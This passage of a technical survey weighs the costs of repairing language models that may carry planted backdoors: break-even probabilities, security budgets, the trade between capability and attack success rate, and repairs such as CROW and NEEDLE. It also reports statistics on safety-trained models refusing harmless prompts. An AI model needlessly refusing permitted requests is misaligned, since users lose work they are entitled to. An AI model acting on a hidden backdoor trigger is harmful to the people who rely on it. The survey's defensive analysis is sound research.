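| Dynamic: defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Dynamic: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Dynamic: return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty, the static defender buys one extra defence to be safe. The dynamic defender buys fewer and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return because it spends less of its money on threats that never materialise. With more uncertainty, the static defender buys nothing, since any defence would probably be in the wrong place. The dynamic defender still buys seven defences at the start, even though it can wait.

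Payment cards show the same pattern. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. The banks didn't expect this to happen so quickly, and many later introduced card readers for online transactions.

Two features of the model limit the case for waiting. Each attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value, so none is ruinous. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore acknowledge that public policy may still need to correct for harm to others. Waiting is also less attractive when defences have large up-front costs, because at moderate uncertainty the dynamic defender then does better by buying more at the start.

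Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a rational attacker. Their defender spreads a fixed budget over possible routes of attack and gradually moves money towards the routes that attackers use. Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence, even though the defender didn't know the routes in advance. With budget B, m routes that are equally hard to defend, and T attacks, the average gap is at most

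B√(log m / 2T) + B(log m + 1)/T

if we measure difficulty so that each route counts as 1. With 25 routes, the gap is at most 17% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.3% after 10,000. After five attacks, the bound is 141% of the budget, which is no real guarantee. The result therefore suits a company that sees many attacks on many models better than someone with a single suspect checkpoint.

Barth and colleagues assume that no attack is catastrophic and that the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty. They advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving less weight to older ones, rather than overreact to the latest.

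### When to repair after a report

The dynamic strategy for a compromised model is to leave the weights alone, watch for failures, and patch each trigger that someone reports. Such a patch can work well. Gao and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less using only one unsafe reply. The alternative, a broad repair in advance, reduces capability even if the model is clean.

Let q be the probability that the model has a backdoor, H the harm it would do before a patch arrives, and s the share of that harm that a broad repair would prevent. If the defender would have to patch the reported trigger in either case, repairing in advance is better when

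s × q × H > c × K

where c × K is the value of the capability lost to the broad repair. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the broad repair cost 5 units and reduced the ASR to 30%, and the model had a backdoor with probability 5%. The condition becomes 0.7 × 0.05 × H > 5, so H has to exceed about 143 units.

Suppose the backdoor does 10 units of harm a day. If users report it within three days and the patch takes another day, H is 40 and the defender should wait. If the backdoor goes unnoticed for a month, H is 300 and the broad repair is better. The break-even point is about two weeks, so better monitoring can substitute for repair.

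Patching quickly doesn't help if the first use does most of the damage, and the low-stakes argument also fails in that case. If one triggered answer could cause 10,000 units of harm, the broad repair is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.07%, however quickly the defender could patch the model afterwards.

A planted backdoor also differs from the threats in Böhme and Moore's model. Their attacker pays for each attack and so starts with the cheapest, which shows the defender where to spend next. An attacker who has planted several triggers has already paid for all of them. They can use an expendable one first and save the most harmful for later, in which case the defender learns little about the most harmful one from the first report. The report does raise the probability that there are other backdoors, and in the earlier Bayesian example this was enough to justify adding the broad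 repair.

The capability lost to repeated patches also adds up. If each patch removes 2 units of capability, three remove more than the broad repair does. The defender should then compare the broad repair with the whole series of patches they expect to need.

### How much to spend

The best-known formula for a security budget comes from a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out its three quantities: the probability p of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds if the defender spends nothing more, and the loss ℓ from a success. The expected loss without further spending is X = p × v × ℓ. Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z,v), and the defender chooses the z that minimises

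p × S(z,v) × ℓ + z

The model assumes that more spending always helps, but with diminishing returns. It also assumes that the defender cares only about the average outcome and that the attacker doesn't react.

In one of the two types of S that Gordon and Loeb studied, each extra dollar lowers an attack's chance of success by the same percentage. The total cost is then Xe^(−kz) + z, where X is the expected loss with no spending, z is the amount spent, and k measures how effective the spending is. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = log(kX)/k, so the best budget is a share log(kX)/(kX) of X, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Here kX is the expected loss that the first dollar prevents.

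| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best budget, as share of X | Loss that remains, as share of X |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% | 100% |
| $2 | 35% | 50% |
| $2.72 | 37% | 37% |
| $10 | 23% | 10% |
| $100 | 5% | 1% |

So 37% is an upper limit. A very effective defence needs a much smaller budget, and an ineffective one is not worth funding. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that spending may not be justified when vulnerability is already low. With this type of S, it may also not be justified when v is close to 1, because k is then close to zero.

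According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the ceiling holds when S is log-convex, meaning each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the last or a smaller one. Gordon and Loeb had conjectured that it might hold more generally, but Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case where the best budget is as high as 50% of the expected loss.

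Model repairs can easily break the rule because they come in fixed sizes. In the earlier example, the expected loss before the test was 5 units, and the best choice was a patch that cost 2 units, or 40% of that loss. If a single repair removed all the risk and nothing cheaper helped, it would be worth buying at any price below the expected loss.

A strategic attacker can raise the budget further. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds such an attacker to the model and finds that the original formula generally recommends spending too little. A defender who cares only about the average loss may reasonably spend up to the whole loss from a breach, not just a share of the expected loss.

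Estimating p often introduces more error than choosing S. If a backdoor would cost a company $10 million and the probability that an attacker successfully uses one is between 1% and 10%, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $1 million. The 37% ceiling is therefore between $37,000 and $370,000.

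## How much capability does each objective give up?

Lost capability affects every use of the model, but a backdoor does harm only if the model has one and someone enters the trigger. Suppose a model answers a million questions a day and a repair raises its error rate by one percentage point, adding 10,000 errors a day. If the model is certain to have a backdoor and an attacker would use the trigger ten times a day, each of those ten bad answers must do at least as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors to justify the repair. If the chance of a backdoor is only 5%, each must do at least as much harm as 20,000.

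### The break-even probability

Suppose a light repair loses capability K₁ and leaves a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of A₁, while a stronger repair loses more capability, K₂, and leaves a lower ASR, A₂. If q is the probability that the model has a backdoor that someone will use, the expected losses are

q × h × A₁ + c × K₁ and q × h × A₂ + c × K₂

The stronger repair has the lower expected loss when q is above

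q* = c(K₂ − K₁) / (h(A₁ − A₂))

Kim and colleagues' averages over six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B give a realistic example. CROW left an ASR of 5.00% and lost 14.80% of the model's benchmark performance. Li and Kim's method left an ASR of 37.58%, and performance rose by 1.64%. CROW therefore loses 16.44 points more performance and lowers the ASR by a further 0.326, so q* is about 50.5 × c/h.

| Harm of a backdoor that always works, in points of capability | CROW is better if the probability of a backdoor is above |
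|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% |

Minimax gives the same answer as setting q to 1, because the worst case for either repair is that the backdoor exists. It therefore picks CROW whenever the harm exceeds 50.5 points. At a harm of 100 points, it picks CROW even for a defender who thinks the model is probably clean. That choice makes sense on average only if the probability of a backdoor is above 50%, which the minimax calculation doesn't show. A defender who prefers minimax can still work out this threshold, q*, and judge whether a probability that high is believable.

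Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses the highest plausible value of q. If a defender using DRO thinks q is between 1% and 10% and the harm is 1,000 points, they pick CROW because 10% is above the break-even value of 5%. An expected-case defender whose best estimate is 3% picks Li and Kim's method.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the performance lost by planning for bad cases the "price of robustness", and they proposed a way to reduce it. RSOME's *Robust/Robustness Knapsack*, a guide to a software package for robust optimization, sets out a problem from their 2004 paper. Someone wants to pack the most valuable selection of goods without exceeding a weight limit b, but each good's weight may differ from its expected weight wᵢ by up to δᵢ. With xᵢ equal to 1 for goods they pack and 0 for the rest, the selection must satisfy

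Σ (wᵢ + zᵢδᵢ)xᵢ ≤ b for every z in the set Z

Each zᵢ lies between −1 and 1. In the full worst case, every good has its greatest possible weight. Bertsimas and Sim instead limit the sum of the absolute values of the zᵢ to a budget, Γ. If Γ = 2, for example, at most two goods can have their greatest possible weight at the same time.

The same idea applies to a company with several suspect models. Suppose it runs five models whose backdoors would cause losses of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 if attackers used them, and it can survive a total loss of 70. A strong repair removes the risk from one model and reduces capability by 6 units. All these numbers are invented. Γ is the number of backdoors that attackers might use in the same period. The last column assumes that each model has an independent 10% chance of an attack.

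| Γ | Models that get the strong repair | Capability lost | Chance of losing more than 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | 0 | 2.2% |
| 2 | The one with a loss of 50 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | Those with losses of 50 and 40 | 12 | 0% |

Preparing for two attacks gives up half as much capability as preparing for all five and removes most of the risk of ruin. Robey and colleagues similarly regained accuracy in their classifiers by ignoring the rarest perturbations. If the expected-case rule leaves out ruin, it selects no repair, because the strong repair prevents an average loss of at most 5 but gives up capability worth 6.

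The low probability in the middle row depends on the attacks being independent. If one attacker poisoned data that all five models share, the attacker might use all the backdoors at once. If the chance of that were 10%, the company would still have a 10% chance of losing more than 70 after repairing the riskiest model.

### Weighing accuracy and ASR equally

The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Wei and colleagues use to compare repairs, assumes a fixed exchange rate between accuracy and ASR:

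DER = (max(0, reduction in ASR) − max(0, loss of accuracy) + 1) / 2

One point of accuracy counts as much as one point of attack success rate (ASR). Let t be the share of all inputs that contain the trigger. A one-point rise in ASR adds errors in proportion to t, and a one-point loss of accuracy adds them in proportion to 1 − t. Equal weighting is therefore reasonable if a successful attack does (1 − t)/t times as much harm as an ordinary error.

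If half the inputs contain the trigger, that ratio is 1. A spam filter could come close to this, because spammers would put a working trigger in every message. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a successful attack must be 999 times as harmful as an ordinary error. A coding assistant that inserts an attacker's access key could meet that condition, but a chatbot that insults someone probably wouldn't. The DER therefore gives accuracy too little weight for the chatbot, and it may give ASR too little weight for the coding assistant if a single compromised program could be disastrous.

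The rating can also favour a useless model. The CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor had a clean accuracy of 93.47% and an ASR of 99.92%. If a repair made it label every image "cat", its accuracy would fall to 10% and its ASR to zero, for a DER of 58.2. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which kept the accuracy at 92.97%, scored only 57.27. The formula also doesn't penalise a repair that makes a backdoor stronger, because it counts any rise in ASR as zero.

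### How much protection a little accuracy costs

How much ASR rises for a given gain in accuracy can vary greatly within a single repair method. D3 pushes weights away from their starting values, and its setting λ controls how heavily it penalises a high loss on clean images, so a higher λ favours accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested five values of λ on networks with the BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors. The last column is the rise in average ASR divided by the gain in average accuracy, both measured from the row above.

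| λ | Average accuracy | Average ASR | Worst ASR | ASR points per accuracy point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 | – |
| 10 | 92.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 92.40 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 30 | 92.42 | 2.27 | 4.28 | 69 |
| 40 | 92.49 | 9.40 | 23.36 | 102 |

Increasing λ from 10 (the default) to 40 raises average accuracy by 0.37 points, but it also raises average ASR by 9.06 points and worst-case ASR by 22.62. Each point of accuracy gained therefore comes with a rise of about 24 points in average ASR and 61 points in worst-case ASR. The worst-case figure is higher because the Blended backdoor accounts for 85% of the total rise, while the other two backdoors stay weak and lower the average.

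Raising λ from 10 to 40 adds about 24 percentage points of error on inputs with the trigger for each point it removes on clean inputs. This trade can be acceptable if every error does the same harm and fewer than about 4% of inputs contain the trigger, because the network then makes fewer errors in total. Few defenders would accept it for a traffic-sign detector, where an error on an input with the trigger could kill someone.

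Accuracy levels off as λ rises because there is little left to gain, while the backdoor recovers faster and faster. To explain this, Wei and colleagues assume that the compromised weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer. Near a minimum, the loss grows with roughly the square of the distance, so halving the weights' distance from their starting values would leave about a quarter of the repair's effect on the backdoor.

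The rates in the last two rows are imprecise because a gain of 0.02 points is only about six of the 30,000 images in the three tests. But the overall pattern is clear, and the choice of objective hardly matters here. If a point of accuracy is worth one point of ASR, the expected-case rule and minimax both choose λ = 10. The expected-case rule switches to λ = 20 when a point of average accuracy is worth about 2.0 points of ASR, and minimax switches at about 2.4. Neither chooses λ = 40 until a point of average accuracy is worth roughly 100 points of ASR.

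### Benchmark losses in language models

For a language model, the measured loss of capability depends heavily on the benchmark. Li and Kim planted a BadNets backdoor that made Llama-2-7B-Chat insult users, then tested several repairs. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and the last column averages eight tests of common sense, reading and science.

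| Model | ASR | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | 22.97 | 6.27 | 66.30 |
| Compromised | 59.30 | 13.57 | 3.52 | 62.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.00 | 17.52 | 5.76 | 65.02 |
| Pruning | 36.30 | 7.50 | 2.83 | 61.56 |
| Quantization | 31.50 | 16.30 | 3.25 | 64.83 |
| CROW | 21.11 | 12.05 | 5.54 | 64.85 |

Pruning lowered the score on the eight tests by only 1.2 points, but it cut the compromised model's mathematics score by almost half. A defender who measured only the eight tests would have concluded that pruning did little harm to capability. The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score 4 points above the compromised model's, but left it more than 5 points below the score before the attack. The compromised model is the right baseline for deciding whether to repair it, while the score before the attack matters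 more to someone who could replace it with a clean model.

Li and Kim's own method cut the ASR to 2.51%, with a GSM8K score of 17.63 and an MT-Bench score of 5.68. It was the most effective repair and among those that gave up the least capability.

Giving up more capability doesn't guarantee better protection. Kim and colleagues found that CROW reduced Qwen3-4B's capability by 4.49% and still left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 63.25%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that CROW consistently lowered a Llama-2 model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper suggests that the training that planted the backdoor had also improved the model, so undoing it removed some of the improvement. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes and doesn't change its weights, weakened the backdoors substantially with little effect on the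 scores.

A single method can also give up more capability when a defender edits more layers. Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE normally edits layers 12 to 34 of Gemma. Against one insult backdoor, this left an ASR of 3% and lost 0.21% of capability. Editing all 34 layers reduced the ASR to zero but lost 4.05%. By the formula for q*, removing the last 3% is worthwhile only if q × h is above 128 points of capability.

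Benchmarks can also miss changes in a model's behaviour. Clean fine-tuning slightly improved Gemma's scores, but it changed the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts 18 times as much as NEEDLE did, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This change may be harmless, but a company that had tested its product on the old model would have to test it again.

### Lost reasoning and needless refusals

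Several repairs, including BEEAR and Patcher, train a model to refuse harmful requests. Research on ordinary safety training shows that this can reduce a model's capability, although the models in these studies had no planted backdoors. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One set of answers consisted of short refusals and the other included long reasoning. The accuracy figures average three tests of mathematics and science.

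| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| Then trained on answers with reasoning | 56.31% | 30.80% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The longer answers lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO-32B, they lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

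Later methods avoid much of this loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, and others train on safety examples written by a reasoning model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning together. At each step they compare the safety gradient g_s with the reasoning gradient g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace g_s with

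g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that would directly harm reasoning. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps and for the reasoning tasks in the training data.

On a 7-billion-weight model, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. But the score on one of the five, the coding test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a loss of about 15% for a company that used the model for programming.

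None of those five tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this separately, with harmless prompts that look harmful. The safety score averages the results of two tests that use harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 4.67% | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00% | 94.26 |
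| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67% | 97.05 |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.67% | 98.99 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.33% | 96.05 |

Adding harmless examples to the training cut needless refusals by 25 points and lowered the safety score by only 3. A defender who looked only at the worst harmful request would reject that trade, although most users would benefit from it. Even the improved model refused almost five times as many of the harmless test prompts as the original model did. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower.

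### A low ASR doesn't mean the model works again

Critics of the attack success rate (ASR) point out that it can fall without the model becoming useful again. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "I am sorry, I cannot help with that", and after a repair the model answers "We are sorry, we cannot help". A test that looks for the exact original sentence gives an ASR of zero. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts are also unchanged, the failure appears in neither term of the defender's loss.

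Testing whether correct answers have returned avoids this problem. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a backdoor that made the model give wrong answers to GSM8K problems. After the repair, the model answered 70.5% of 200 test problems correctly with the unknown trigger and 72.0% without it. The difference is only three answers, which is good evidence of recovery.

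The harm from useless replies to a trigger depends on who enters it. If the trigger is a nonsense word that only the attacker knows, a useless reply does little harm. If it is an ordinary phrase such as "Current year: 2024", innocent users will get useless replies too, and the defender should count these as lost capability.

### Does worst-case repair always cost more?

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that some methods that search for harmful inputs give up more capability, but they don't support the same conclusion about low worst-case ASRs in general. The table averages results over five of their attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LF and Input-aware).

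| Repair | Change in clean accuracy | Average ASR | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.4 | 39.0 | 96.1 |
| ANP | −0.2 | 26.7 | 84.9 |
| I-BAU | −4.1 | 25.8 | 50.5 |
| SAU | −1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| FT-SAM | +0.8 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| D3 | +0.4 | **0.5** | **1.3** |

I-BAU and SAU, the two methods that search for harmful inputs, lost the most accuracy. I-BAU lost more than SAU and protected the network less. But D3 had the lowest worst-case ASR and kept as much accuracy as plain fine-tuning, so strong protection didn't require giving up extra accuracy.

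A larger uncertainty set needn't reduce capability further. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues raised the size limit on triggers, I-BAU's accuracy barely changed.

Some repairs for language models also give up little capability. Lin and colleagues found that Locphylax, which had the lowest worst-case ASR in their main tests, raised the average MMLU score by 0.53 points compared with the compromised models. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that pruning was the only older repair that weakened every kind of attack, but it badly damaged ordinary performance. The paper's own method, RACER, lowered the average ASR by 97.5 points and kept performance close to that of the unrepaired models. The inventors of these methods ran the tests themselves. Li and Kim's method left far more backdoors working when Kim and colleagues tried it, so a defender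 should expect less protection on a new model. The method still did not reduce capability on average in that independent test.

The minimax choice can even be the repair that loses less accuracy. In the earlier comparison of four repairs against seven attacks, the minimax choice, ANP, lost slightly less accuracy than Neural Cleanse, the expected-case choice, but protected somewhat less well against the average attack.
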